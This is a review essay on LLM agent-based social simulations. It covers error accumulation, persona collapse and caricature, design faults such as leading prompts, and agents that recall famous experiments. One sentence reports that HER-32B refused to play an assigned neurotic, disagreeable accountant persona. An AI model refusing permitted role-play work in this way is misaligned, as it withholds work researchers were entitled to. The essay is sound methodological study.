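All eight models predicted effects better than they reproduced them, and the lowest simulation score was 0.140. The rules GLM-5.3 wrote show that the simulated environments allowed the right results, but it had full details of how each environment worked when it wrote them, so they don't show that simple rules describe people well.

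When the team put GLM-5.3's own prediction into the agents' prompts, the score rose only to 0.520, a change small enough to be due to chance. Paraphrasing the instruction that tells the agents to play their roles had a larger effect, with scores ranging from 0.220 to 0.593. Some of the gap between 0.847 and 0.453 may therefore come from the wording of that instruction, though even the best paraphrase scored well below the predictions.

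Two of the experiments illustrate the propositions. In one, which resembles the herding experiment that Yang and colleagues ran in *OASIS*, 12 readers vote on a comment in turn. In the detailed example, every reader liked the comment, whatever its starting score, even though the model playing the readers had predicted that the initial like would matter.

The other experiment compares how a new behaviour spreads through two networks, each with two initial adopters and 14 other members. One network is clustered, meaning that people's contacts tend to know each other, and the other has random links. The human study found more adoption in the clustered network, presumably because people heard about the behaviour from several contacts. One simulated run found the opposite, even though half of the agents who heard about the behaviour adopted it in both networks. In the random network, all 14 heard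 and 7 adopted. In the clustered network, the four agents who linked the adopters' neighbourhood to the rest all declined, so only 8 heard and 4 adopted.

The team expected more such failures where more steps lie between the change and the outcome. They sorted the experiments into four levels, from those settled by a single action to those that depend on strategy, combining information or passing knowledge down through generations. With each higher level, the simulated effect moved about half a standard deviation away from the human direction, after adjusting for the model and other factors.

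This is only moderate evidence that errors build up along the way, because the team assigned the levels by hand, the 30 experiments differ in many other ways, and there are clear exceptions. The voting experiment is at the lowest level, yet its average score across all models was 0. An experiment on groups that solve problems with only occasional contact is at the highest level, and every model reproduced the direction of its result in every run.

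### Responses to every possible history

None of this proves that realistic individuals can't make a realistic group. It depends on what "matching each individual" includes. *Bias Cascade* writes the probability of everything that happens in a group as a product:

P(whole course) = P(start) × the product over all rounds of [P(actions | history) × P(new situation | history, actions)]

P(actions | history) is the probability of what all the members do in a round, given everything that has happened so far. If this probability is the same for agents and people after every possible history, and the environment also works the same way, then all the factors are equal. Every course of events, and therefore every group outcome, has the same probability in both groups. For simple choices in small groups, researchers can measure an agent's complete response rule and predict the group's behaviour from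 it.

The probability has to cover all the members' actions together, because two people may act alike for reasons missing from the recorded history, such as a glance they exchanged or news they both read that morning. In most simulations, the program calls the model separately for each agent, so within a round the agents' actions can depend on each other only through what is in their prompts.

In practice, tests of individual agents cover very few of the possible histories. Fadel and colleagues' simulation has 25 agents, each with seven possible stances. After one round, there are 7²⁵, or about 10²¹, possible combinations of stances, and the agents respond to one another's sentences, which can vary far more. A two-hour interview or a survey of 177 questions can show how an agent responds to an interviewer or a survey, but it shows much less about what the agent does in round seven, after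 three neighbours have changed their minds.

Extra tests would help most if they covered situations the group actually reaches. In the square, researchers could learn almost everything they need by asking what each person does when exactly one other is rioting. But the situations a group reaches depend on how its members behave, so researchers may not know what to test until they have simulated the group.

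### How errors accumulate

A similar problem occurs in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. A program that learns to drive from a good driver sees few examples of a car heading off the road. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that after one mistake, the program may face situations the expert never faced, and so make more mistakes.

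Suppose the program has a 0.1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step. If it always recovers immediately, it makes 0.1 mistakes on average in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200. If it never recovers, every step after the first mistake is also wrong, and it averages about 5 wrong steps in 100 and about 19 in 200, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of wrong steps. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies this to language model agents, whose error in the worst case grows with the square of the number of steps. The growth can be linear if the agent also trains on situations it reached itself, with an expert showing what to do there.

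Agents face the same risk in Chuang and colleagues' full simulations, where no human messages bring the conversation back on track.

A simulation with 25 agents and ten rounds has 250 turns. Say that each turn has an independent 1 per cent chance of a divergence, meaning that an agent writes something its human counterpart wouldn't have written in the same place. The chance of at least one divergence is

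1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

or about 92 per cent, so nearly every run leaves the human path somewhere. The errors may well not be independent if all the agents run on the same model. In the extreme case, where the agents in a round either all diverge or all don't, the chance of any divergence in ten rounds is only about 10 per cent, but when it happens, it affects all 25 agents at once.

An error in one person's threshold can also be harmless, depending on whose threshold it is and whether the error is upward or downward. In the square with thresholds from 0 to 99, lowering any one person's threshold still gives a riot of 100. Raising the last person's threshold from 99 to 100 leaves 99 rioters, which is nearly the same result, but raising the threshold of the person at 50 to 51 stops the riot at 50.

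*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that plain copying often works despite the worst-case theory, and that it solved the benchmarks commonly used in the field. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) adds that when programs do better after training on situations their own actions lead to, task length may not be the reason.

Random errors can even make a group more predictable. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds a little randomness to people's decisions in Granovetter's model. Someone with a threshold of 25 per cent joins with a probability of 0.5 when 25 per cent are rioting and 0.27 when 20 per cent are. Averaged over all situations, people depart from their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time.

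Macy and Evtushenko drew crowds of 100 from the normal distribution at its tipping point, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Without randomness in individual decisions, about a quarter of the crowds ended in a nearly complete riot and the others failed, depending on which thresholds were drawn. With randomness, every crowd reached a full riot within about 25 steps, because somebody eventually joined before their threshold was met and prompted others to follow. Crowds of 1,000 took about 10 steps. But groups of 10 remained almost as unpredictable as they were without randomness, and many simulated discussions are closer to this size.

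The exact mix of thresholds mattered less in the large crowds, so small mistakes in the agents' thresholds should matter less too. But the randomness also raised the average share of the crowd that rioted from about 25 per cent to 100 per cent. If people are somewhat erratic and agents are too consistent, a simulated riot could fail to spread where a human one would. Predicting each person's most likely action isn't enough, because the group's outcome also depends on how often people do something else.

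### Amplification and contraction

Taillandier and colleagues call this problem the "micro-to-macro validity gap". Faults in the language model cause faults in the agents' behaviour, which spread from agent to agent and can produce a group pattern that looks plausible but has the wrong causes. They describe two ways interaction can make the group's faults worse than the sum of the agents' faults.

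The first is amplification. Researchers could corrupt a small share ε of the agents' memories, run the simulation with and without the corruption, and measure the difference E between the two group outcomes. If E is proportional to ε, the error reaches the group outcome without being amplified. If E grows like ε², doubling the corruption quadruples the difference, which can happen when a group is close to a tipping point. The difference may also grow over time. If it increases by 10 per cent each round, it is 2.6 times as large after ten rounds. Taillandier and colleagues test growth with ε and growth over time separately, because a group can pass one test and fail the other.

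Taillandier and colleagues also propose testing whether interaction matters by replacing the agents with ones that ignore each other but choose each action as often as the originals did. In the two-player example above, these replacements would succeed half the time whether or not the experiment gave them any information. Comparing them with the language models would show that the models' responses to each other matter, but not that people respond in the opposite way. Taillandier and colleagues report no measurements from any of the tests they propose.

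In contraction, the opposite of amplification, all the agents move towards the base model's default position regardless of their personas, and the differences between them shrink. For example, suppose the default is neutral, at 0, and each round moves every agent a fifth of the way there. An agent that starts strongly against, at −1, is at −0.8 after one round and about −0.11 after ten. An agent that starts strongly for, at +1, is at about +0.11 after ten.

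This kind of error is easy to miss because the simulation looks stable. If researchers rerun it with different random choices, or corrupt a few memories, the agents end up in nearly the same place. Repeated runs can reveal amplification, because small differences produce visibly different groups, but a contracting group reaches the same wrong result each time. To detect the error, researchers need to compare the simulation with a human group. They also need a solo reference to tell whether the conversation is responsible.

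## The case that simulated populations are too uniform before they interact

Another explanation is that a simulated group has less variety than a human group even before its members interact. The personas may describe hundreds of very different people, but the agents that play them respond too much alike.

### The average persona

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, argue that language model agents tend to act as an "average persona". Their typical behavior is often close to people's, but too few of them deviate from it. For example, in one game each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the pick closest to two thirds of the average wins. Both people's and GPT-4's choices peaked at 33, 50 and 66, but people also picked plenty of numbers between those peaks, which GPT-4 rarely did.

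How much this matters depends on the research question. Wu and colleagues suggest asking whether the question would still have an answer if every agent were the population's average member. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, households that all have the same mild preference still sort themselves into separate neighbourhoods, so uniform agents may be good enough. In Granovetter's riot, by contrast, the average threshold in the crowd of 100 is 49.5, and 100 people with that threshold would all wait for somebody else to start. Wu and colleagues think variance is also essential for studying inequality, polarisation and the influence of small minorities.

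Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their agents with human data or earlier findings. All fourteen checked the average, but only nine checked the variance. Seven of the nine found less variance than among people, and none claimed to match the human level. The low variance appeared across several model families, different randomness settings, and populations of two agents to a million, so Wu and colleagues blame the models more than the experimental design. It is hard to settle that with nine studies that differ in so many ways, and the models they used are now old.

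*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* compared digital twins of real people with the people themselves. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026).

### Three measures of persona collapse

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call this problem persona collapse and measure the form it takes. They drew 2,000 combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, politics, hobbies, criminal record and personality traits. After they removed incomplete or contradictory combinations, such as a five-year-old accountant, 1,144 personas remained.

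Eight models played every persona in three tasks. They took a 44-question personality test, judged 131 moral dilemmas, and introduced themselves in writing three times. They answered the first two tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. For the personality test, the team also had the answers of 2,058 Americans.

Each person or agent is a point in a 44-dimensional space, with their 44 answers as coordinates, so two who answer alike are close together. The three measures describe the resulting cloud of points.

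Coverage is how much of the human cloud the agents reach. Draw a sphere around each person that extends to their k-th nearest fellow human, then count the spheres that contain at least one agent:

coverage = (1/N) × Σ 1[dⱼ ≤ rⱼ]

Here N is the number of people, dⱼ is the distance from person j to the nearest agent, and rⱼ is the radius of person j's sphere. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

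Uniformity is how evenly the agents spread over the region they occupy. Pick some agents at random and equally many random locations in that region, and measure how far each is from the nearest other agent:

H = Σ(distances from locations) / [Σ(distances from locations) + Σ(distances from agents)]

With randomly scattered agents, the two sums are about equal and H is about 0.5. If the agents form tight clusters, each agent has a close neighbour but most random locations fall in the gaps between clusters, so H rises towards 1. An H of 0.91 means that the random locations are, on average, about ten times as far from the nearest agent as agents are from their nearest neighbours. If the agents are spaced like a grid, H falls towards 0.

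Complexity is the number of independent ways in which neighbours differ. It's needed because a thin, winding line of agents could pass close to most people and score well on coverage. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

complexity = −1 / [average of log(rᵢ/rₖ) for i = 1 to k − 1]

Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an estimated dimension of about 1, as on a line. Neighbours at 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give about 11. A space with many dimensions has much more room far from a point than close to it, so the point's nearest neighbours tend to be about equally far away.

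The table has the results for the personality test. Its last two columns concern how well agents followed their assigned traits.

| | Coverage | H | Complexity | Trait fidelity (ρ) | High–low gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
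| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No model comes close to people on all three measures. Qwen3-4B reached 80 per cent of the human neighbourhoods, but with half the human complexity. MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, scored very well on H and complexity, but its answers varied in ways that people's don't, and it reached only 6 per cent of the human neighbourhoods. Much of its variety was also noise. When it introduced the same persona three times, the texts differed almost as much as introductions of different personas. More spread is therefore not always an improvement. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports the same for simulated surveys, where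 a wide spread can accompany a badly wrong average.

The collapse also depends on the task. On the personality test, CoSER-Llama-8B used only the answers 1, 3 and 5, and chose 3 in 84 per cent of cases. On the moral dilemmas, it used the widest range of answers of any model. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on personality but the narrowest range on the moral dilemmas. For 17 of the 131 dilemmas, it gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas.

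A larger population doesn't solve this. Xiao and colleagues repeated the analysis with random subsets of 50 to 1,100 personas. As they added personas, coverage and complexity rose slowly but stayed far below the human level, and the clustering got worse. If the model has only a few typical ways of answering, each additional persona mostly adds another point to an existing cluster. The team extends this conclusion to collections of a billion personas, far more than they tested, though nothing in the trend suggests that it would reverse.

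### What the comparison with people leaves open

Xiao and colleagues built the personas as a stress test. Their random combinations of attributes don't represent any real population, and they come from several countries, while the human participants were all Americans. The team considers its estimates conservative, because the whole world's population would be harder to cover than one country's. But an agent playing a Nigerian retiree could also fall outside the American participants' neighbourhoods because such a person really would differ from them.

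The Americans answered as themselves, so their answers reflect their whole lives, along with passing moods and careless clicks, which all add complexity. A prompt with 26 attributes contains much less information, so even a perfect actor given only that prompt might produce a less complex population.

In one check that avoids the mismatch, the team gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the same 2,058 Americans and plotted the people's and agents' answers on a two-dimensional map. The people's answers spread across the map, while the agents' answers fell into separate clusters. Such maps can exaggerate gaps, but the result makes it less likely that the odd personas alone caused the collapse.

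Whether more information about each person helps apparently depends on the kind of information. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that adding attributes to personas moved them closer together in the models' representations. In Park and colleagues' study, by contrast, interviews and other survey answers brought the spread closer to the human level. A person's own account of their life may be harder to reduce to a type than a list of labels. The eight models in Xiao and colleagues' test were also mostly small, and none was a leading commercial model.

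### Faithful agents and exaggerated groups

The two trait columns contain the most important result for simulated groups. Each persona was assigned a low, neutral or high level of a trait such as extraversion. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the assigned level and the agent's test score, and it exceeds 0.9 for five of the eight models. By the usual standard for a single agent, these five models play their personas very well.

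Xiao and colleagues then compared the agents assigned a high level with those assigned a low one, using Cohen's d:

d = (average of high group − average of low group) / standard deviation within the groups

For all five faithful models, d was above 6. Personality differences between groups of people usually have a d between 0.1 and 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, two groups with a d of 0.5 overlap by about 80 per cent, and two groups with a d of 6 overlap by about 0.3 per cent.

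This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because their groups were designed to differ in the trait that the test measures. A fairer human comparison would sort people by extraversion score and compare the top third with the bottom third. If the scores follow a bell curve, this gives a d of about 4. The five faithful models have d values of 7.7 to 13.7, which are still roughly two to three times as large.

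A population can be caricatured like this and too uniform at the same time. Since the answers run from 1 to 5, the averages of two groups can differ by 4 points at most. For d to reach 13.7, the standard deviation within the groups must then be below 0.3 points, so agents with the same assigned level must have scored almost identically. In the following invented example, half of each population is in the low group and half in the high group:

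| | Low average | High average | Standard deviation within groups | Total variance | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Agents | 2.3 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 7 |

The total variance is the variance within the groups plus the square of half the gap between them. The agents' groups are three and a half times as far apart as the people's, but their total variance is about a fifth lower. A researcher who looked only at the total would notice a modest loss of variety but miss the loss of nearly everyone in the middle.

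Selecting models for their fidelity can therefore make the population worse, at least with this measure of fidelity. A rank correlation is high when the high group scores above the low group, even if the agents are too extreme. If each agent gave exactly the same answers as the particular person it simulated, the population's answers would be right too. Low fidelity doesn't help either. MiniMax-M2-Her followed its assigned traits least and had the worst coverage.

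Surveys show a similar combination. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) compared seven models with people from different demographic groups. Given a short profile, six of the models varied too little within groups, and five exaggerated the differences between groups. When the same kind of information came up in a conversation instead, only two still exaggerated the differences between groups, but all seven varied too little within them.

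Models seem to caricature people most on political questions. In an American survey, people's political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles. In the models that *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested, they explain 60 to 69 per cent. But in Xiao and colleagues' moral dilemmas, politics explained at most 0.5 per cent. Agents in that study had to judge, as impartial observers, whether the narrator or somebody else was in the wrong. The instruction to be impartial may have led them to set their personas aside.

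### Training as a cause

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining. In post-training, they train it to be a useful assistant, for example by having it imitate good answers and produce more of the kind people prefer.

Wu and colleagues trace the average persona to the first phase. They argue that learning to predict text rewards common expressions and suppresses rare ones. But suppose 70 per cent of people answer yes to a question. A model that gives "yes" a probability of q receives an average penalty of

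−[0.7 × log q + 0.3 × log(1 − q)]

The penalty is smallest, at 0.61, when q is exactly 0.7. It rises to 0.93 for a model that exaggerates the majority to 95 per cent. Training of this kind should therefore push a model towards the true mix of answers.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove a general version. They measure uniformity by the chance C that two independent answers to the same question match. In the example, this is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 for people and about 0.91 for the exaggerating model. They show that

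|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √(model's penalty − lowest possible penalty)

As the penalty approaches its minimum, the model has to become as varied as people. With too little data, it can end up too uniform or too varied. The team also trained four small models on answers from three large surveys. Before this training, three of the models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After training on enough human answers, all four came close to the human level.

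Learning to predict text therefore does not necessarily make a model's answers uniform. Wu and colleagues could still be right about unusual people. A model's training data contains very little writing by disagreeable accountants with a particular combination of 24 other attributes, so the model may instead give answers that are common among people in general.

The evidence against post-training is stronger. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three models before and after post-training, using 59 survey questions about the economy. Agents played members of groups such as Republicans or people with high incomes and answered in their own words. The differences between groups were about 70 per cent as large as among real people before post-training, and about twice as large as among real people afterwards. The answers also became 8 to 14 times more alike in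 their word pairs, even though the team had turned up the randomness.

The pretrained models made the groups too similar, and the post-trained ones turned them into caricatures with repetitive answers. But the post-trained models were usually better when Grief-Albert and colleagues asked them directly what percentage of a group would choose each answer. A model can evidently have decent information about how much people differ and still fail to reproduce those differences when it plays them. The team suggests that post-training creates one assistant character who then plays all the personas, but allows that it may simply narrow what the model writes.

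Training on people's preferences could produce such narrowing even if the preferences are mild. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that raters tend to favour conventional answers, even among equally correct ones. In the standard form of this training, the best solution is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its old behaviour. Say that a pretrained model gives a conventional answer 60 per cent of the time and an unusual one 40 per cent, and that the conventional answer earns 0.2 more reward. With β = 0.1, the odds of the conventional answer are multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and its share rises to 92 per cent. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct this, because the model is accurately learning what the raters like.

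But a model can lose most of its variety before preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, whose developers released every stage of its training, and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, over 15 tasks. The version that reasons before answering lost 62 per cent of the pretrained model's diversity when it was trained to imitate answers by just two other models, and only 4 points more in preference training. The version that answers directly, which had learned from a broader set of answers, lost 38 per cent at the imitation stage and another 23 points in preference training. Both ended with little more than a third of the original diversity.

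Switching off reasoning didn't restore diversity, and in Xiao and colleagues' test it left Qwen3-32B's coverage unchanged at 0.64. But these losses concern repeated answers to one prompt. In a simulated population every agent has a different prompt, so a model that answered correctly for each persona could still produce a varied group, even if its answer for any one persona never changed. Grief-Albert and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to simulations.

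Training models to play characters didn't help on the personality test. CoSER-Llama-8B is Llama-3.1-8B with further training on characters from literature. That training cut coverage from 0.47 to 0.16 and increased clustering. Similar training lowered Qwen3-32B's coverage from 0.64 to 0.56. HER-32B, which adds reinforcement learning, had more complexity but a coverage of only 0.38. On the moral dilemmas, however, CoSER-Llama-8B and HER-32B used considerably more of the answer scale than the models they started from. Without human answers to the dilemmas, we can't tell whether that was an improvement.

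### Relying on a few attributes

Agents may also be alike because the model uses only the most obvious parts of a persona. In the self-introductions that Xiao and colleagues studied, agents stated their gender 89 per cent of the time and their country 86 per cent, but their age only 30 per cent and their social class 23 per cent. This is weak evidence by itself, since people don't usually tell strangers their social class. But *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that digital twins with a full persona answered more like twins with only demographic facts than like the people they were meant to represent.

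According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), models playing a member of a demographic group tend to answer more as outsiders expect members to answer than as members actually do. HER-32B even refused to play one of Xiao and colleagues' personas, an accountant high in neuroticism and low in agreeableness, partly because such a person might not suit a stable accounting career.

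### Similar answers from different models

Different models also tend to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. Answers from different models typically scored 0.71 to 0.82 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical. Two models from the same developer wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or training on other models' output as possible causes, but leave the question open. If either explanation is right, mixing base models adds less variety than the number of models suggests.

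Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, show that these scores need a better comparison. Two answers to the same request already score about 0.7 when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. That is a fairer baseline for a score of 0.8 than the 0.11 or so for answers to unrelated requests. Some of the effect remains, since the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. People have also used this metaphor since Heraclitus, and neither team has a human sample to show whether people use it less often than models do.

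### From caricatures to a segregated network

Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, examined how such caricatures affect the group. They simulated a social network of 500 agents, with personas based on an American election survey. Besides demographic facts, a persona could include the person's party, past vote, and lists of people and institutions they love or hate. The agents read posts, reposted some and decided whom to follow.

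When agents had full personas, Michailidis and Santos found almost no ties between Democrats and Republicans. On the real Twitter, 20 to 33 per cent of partisan ties crossed party lines. The feed can't explain the difference, since half the posts each agent saw came from an algorithm that favoured the other party.

They then removed each agent's lists of loves and hates, party and past vote, one after another, but kept its liberal or conservative leaning and its views on which problems mattered. Ties between the parties increased significantly. Removing the same lines only from the public profiles that other agents saw made little difference. The agents seem to have treated "you hate Donald Trump" as an instruction, although for the survey participant it was one feeling among many.

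The lines that Michailidis and Santos removed from the personas were true of the people in the survey, so the network became less segregated when the personas left out accurate information. They used one small model, GPT-4o mini, and didn't show that the network ended up within the range found on Twitter.

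## The case that many group results come from the experiment's design

Michailidis and Santos made a simulated network less segregated by deleting a few lines from the personas. Many other group results may depend on choices like this. Agents may agree because of a sentence in the prompt, because of the order in which they act, or because the model is reproducing an experiment from its training data. If so, researchers could easily fix some unrealistic groups, and some realistic ones are realistic for the wrong reasons. Ju, Williams and colleagues raised an early version of this worry in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2024). Since nobody can see how a language model reaches its decisions, it is unclear whether agents behave as researchers intended.

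### Six principles and 576 studies

In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common such faults are. They drew six principles from recurring mistakes in 39 papers, then checked 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
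| Interaction | Agents respond to other agents, not to a summary that the researcher wrote | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents retain something from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't ask for the behaviour that the study reports | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models can't work out which experiment they are in | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the result with human data, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

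Of the 576 studies, 91.1 per cent broke at least one principle and 14 met all six. The others reported too little to judge.

The last three principles account for most of the failures. If every study met the first three, and the chances of meeting the other three were independent, only 0.467 × 0.377 × 0.361, or about 6 per cent, would meet all six. A study with no human data fails Realism, but the missing data only leaves its result untested and doesn't produce the result. So it doesn't follow that 91.1 per cent of the results are wrong.

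The figure for minimal control is rough, because Zhou and colleagues had six language models judge the prompts and the results varied widely. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28 per cent of the studies, while Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73 per cent. The models often flagged assigned personality traits, which the human reviewers considered a legitimate way to make agents differ.

To test unawareness, Zhou and colleagues showed the same six models each study's instructions and asked what the simulation was about. The models answered correctly in 65.2 per cent of cases. No study of bargaining over a fixed sum passed this test, while every study of crowd movement did. In the earlier review of 39 papers, older models had recognised 50.8 per cent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the problem grows as models improve, though some of the increase could be because the two reviews covered different papers.

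### Five experiments repeated

Zhou and colleagues also repeated five published experiments, with and without the suspected faults. One was Liu and colleagues' fake news simulation (2024), which starts with two agents who have heard a false story. In the repeated version, 30 agents talk to randomly chosen peers for 20 rounds. In the original prompt, each agent is told that humans often exhibit confirmation bias and that it should do the same. At the end, an average of 56.1 per cent of the agents believed the story with this instruction, compared with 32.8 per cent without it.

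Agents without the instruction often asked for independent verification. Nearly all groups unanimously rejected scientific falsehoods, such as a story about hurricanes at the equator, within five rounds. Some agents in Fadel and colleagues' simulation get a similar instruction, so some of those groups' behavior may simply be obedience. Zhou and colleagues accept such instructions when the study is explicitly about people with the trait the instruction describes.

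Another experiment concerns balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946. In the version used here, relationships among three people are balanced if all three are friends, if two friends share an enemy, or if all three are enemies. Cisneros-Velarde (2024) told each agent who liked whom and asked whether its opinion of another agent would now be positive or negative. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment, 60.7 per cent of the groups ended balanced, and agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning.

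In the redesigned version, the agents had personalities, described their feelings in their own words and had to work out from conversation who liked whom. Only 34.4 per cent of these groups ended balanced. An agent with two friends who disliked each other typically remarked on the tension and stayed friends with both.

Zhou and colleagues also tested intermediate versions. Replacing the positive and negative labels with free descriptions made almost no difference by itself, although a program had to score them. The version with distinct personalities had 14 percentage points fewer balanced groups than the original, and the version that hid who liked whom had 26 points fewer. Zhou and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the agents no longer recognising the theory. But an agent that doesn't know two of its friends dislike each other also has less reason to choose between them, so missing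 information may explain part of the drop.

The changes to the next two experiments also weakened the original results:

- **Telephone game.** Liu and colleagues (2025) had 15 agents pass on a message "as accurately as possible." Without these words, the meaning faded faster. The difference from chains told to be as inaccurate as possible was not statistically significant.
- **Herding.** Cho and colleagues (2025) told an agent how many others had chosen each answer to a question. Zhou and colleagues had the agent talk to peers who favoured one answer instead. The odds that it would switch were about 1.5 times as high in the original design. If 30 per cent switched after a conversation, for example, about 40 per cent would switch after seeing the numbers.

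Showing agents the numbers is sometimes the more realistic choice, though. Websites show people how many others liked a comment, so a simulation of such a website should probably show its agents the same counts.

In the last experiment, by De Marzo and colleagues (2023), agents join a network one at a time and choose up to three friends from a list of names and friend counts. Human networks often have a few members with very many links. The simulation reproduced this pattern only when the researchers kept shuffling the names, because the model preferred some names to others. Zhou and colleagues hid the friend counts and had each newcomer chat with every existing member. A few very popular agents appeared again, without any shuffling.

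The redesign didn't make the network measurably more lifelike. The exponents that describe how quickly agents become rarer as popularity rises were 1.90 and 2.13, too close to tell apart with five networks of 300 agents. But the redesign does show that a design fault can hide realistic behaviour. A researcher who used only visible counts and unshuffled names might have concluded that agents can't form such networks.

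These comparisons don't show which version is closer to how people behave. For example, nobody knows whether 56 or 33 per cent of a comparable group of humans would have believed the fake news. The experiments also used old models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, so the effects may differ in size with current models.

### Realistic first moves

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared agents with published human results. The benchmark, SILICA, has five settings: a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a set of bargaining games, a game of picking a number from 11 to 20, and a naming game. Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models in 9,115 runs.

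In the public goods game, four players get 20 points each per round and decide how many to put into a pool. Each point in the pool returns 0.4 points to every player, so the group gets 1.6 points but the giver gets back only 0.4. People typically start by giving about half their points, then give less and less.

| Measure | People | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: share given in round 1 | 50% | 8 of 11 |
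| Public goods: share given in round 10 | 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: rounds with cooperation | 20–50% | 0 of 12 |
| Ultimatum game: share offered to the other player | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator game: share given away | 28% | 0 of 12 |

In the public goods game, a model counted as a match only if its average was within 10 percentage points of the human average and the whole 90 per cent confidence interval fell inside that margin.

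The eight matches in round one are weaker evidence than they seem, because giving half is an obvious choice before anything has happened. In every run, the agents on Qwen3-14B and Qwen1.5-7B gave exactly half on average.

After the first round, the agents' contributions mostly moved in the wrong direction. Seven models ended up giving more than at the start, three gave the same and only one gave less. Letting players pay to punish each other raised contributions in the human experiment that Bin Tareaf used as a benchmark, but lowered them in four of the nine models with enough data. A researcher who tested fines on these agents could easily reject a system that works on people.

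Bin Tareaf then varied the design. Some changes altered only the format, such as the order in which the prompt listed the two moves of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Swapping them reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and 40 points in Llama 3.1. Other changes affected what the agents knew or how they had to decide. For example, telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points.

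Most format changes had no such effect. Only 8 of 71 format comparisons showed a significant difference, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to the content. A group should behave differently when its members have selfish personas. The 8 format differences are more worrying because a researcher would have no reason to expect them.

All twelve models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so these results don't tell us how the leading models behave.

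### Remembered experiments

Models train on many descriptions of famous experiments, so an agent that behaves like the original participants may be repeating a result from its training text. Bin Tareaf tested this by changing the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour was no longer rewarded.

In the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players often defect in the last round, when their partner can no longer retaliate. In the altered game, cooperating always earns more. Qwen3-32B's agents cooperated throughout rounds one to nine, then defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. They had nothing to gain by defecting, so they were probably following the usual pattern of the ordinary game.

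The ultimatum game allows a more precise test. One player offers the other a share of 100 points. If the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the second player gets 40 points for rejecting.

An agent should now reject an offer of 20 and accept an offer of 45, whether it remembers the human threshold or compares the offer with 40. Only offers between 30 and 40 can distinguish the two explanations. In the original set-up, the same model played both sides, and seven of nine models never made an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore had every model respond to a fixed set of offers from 10 to 50 points.

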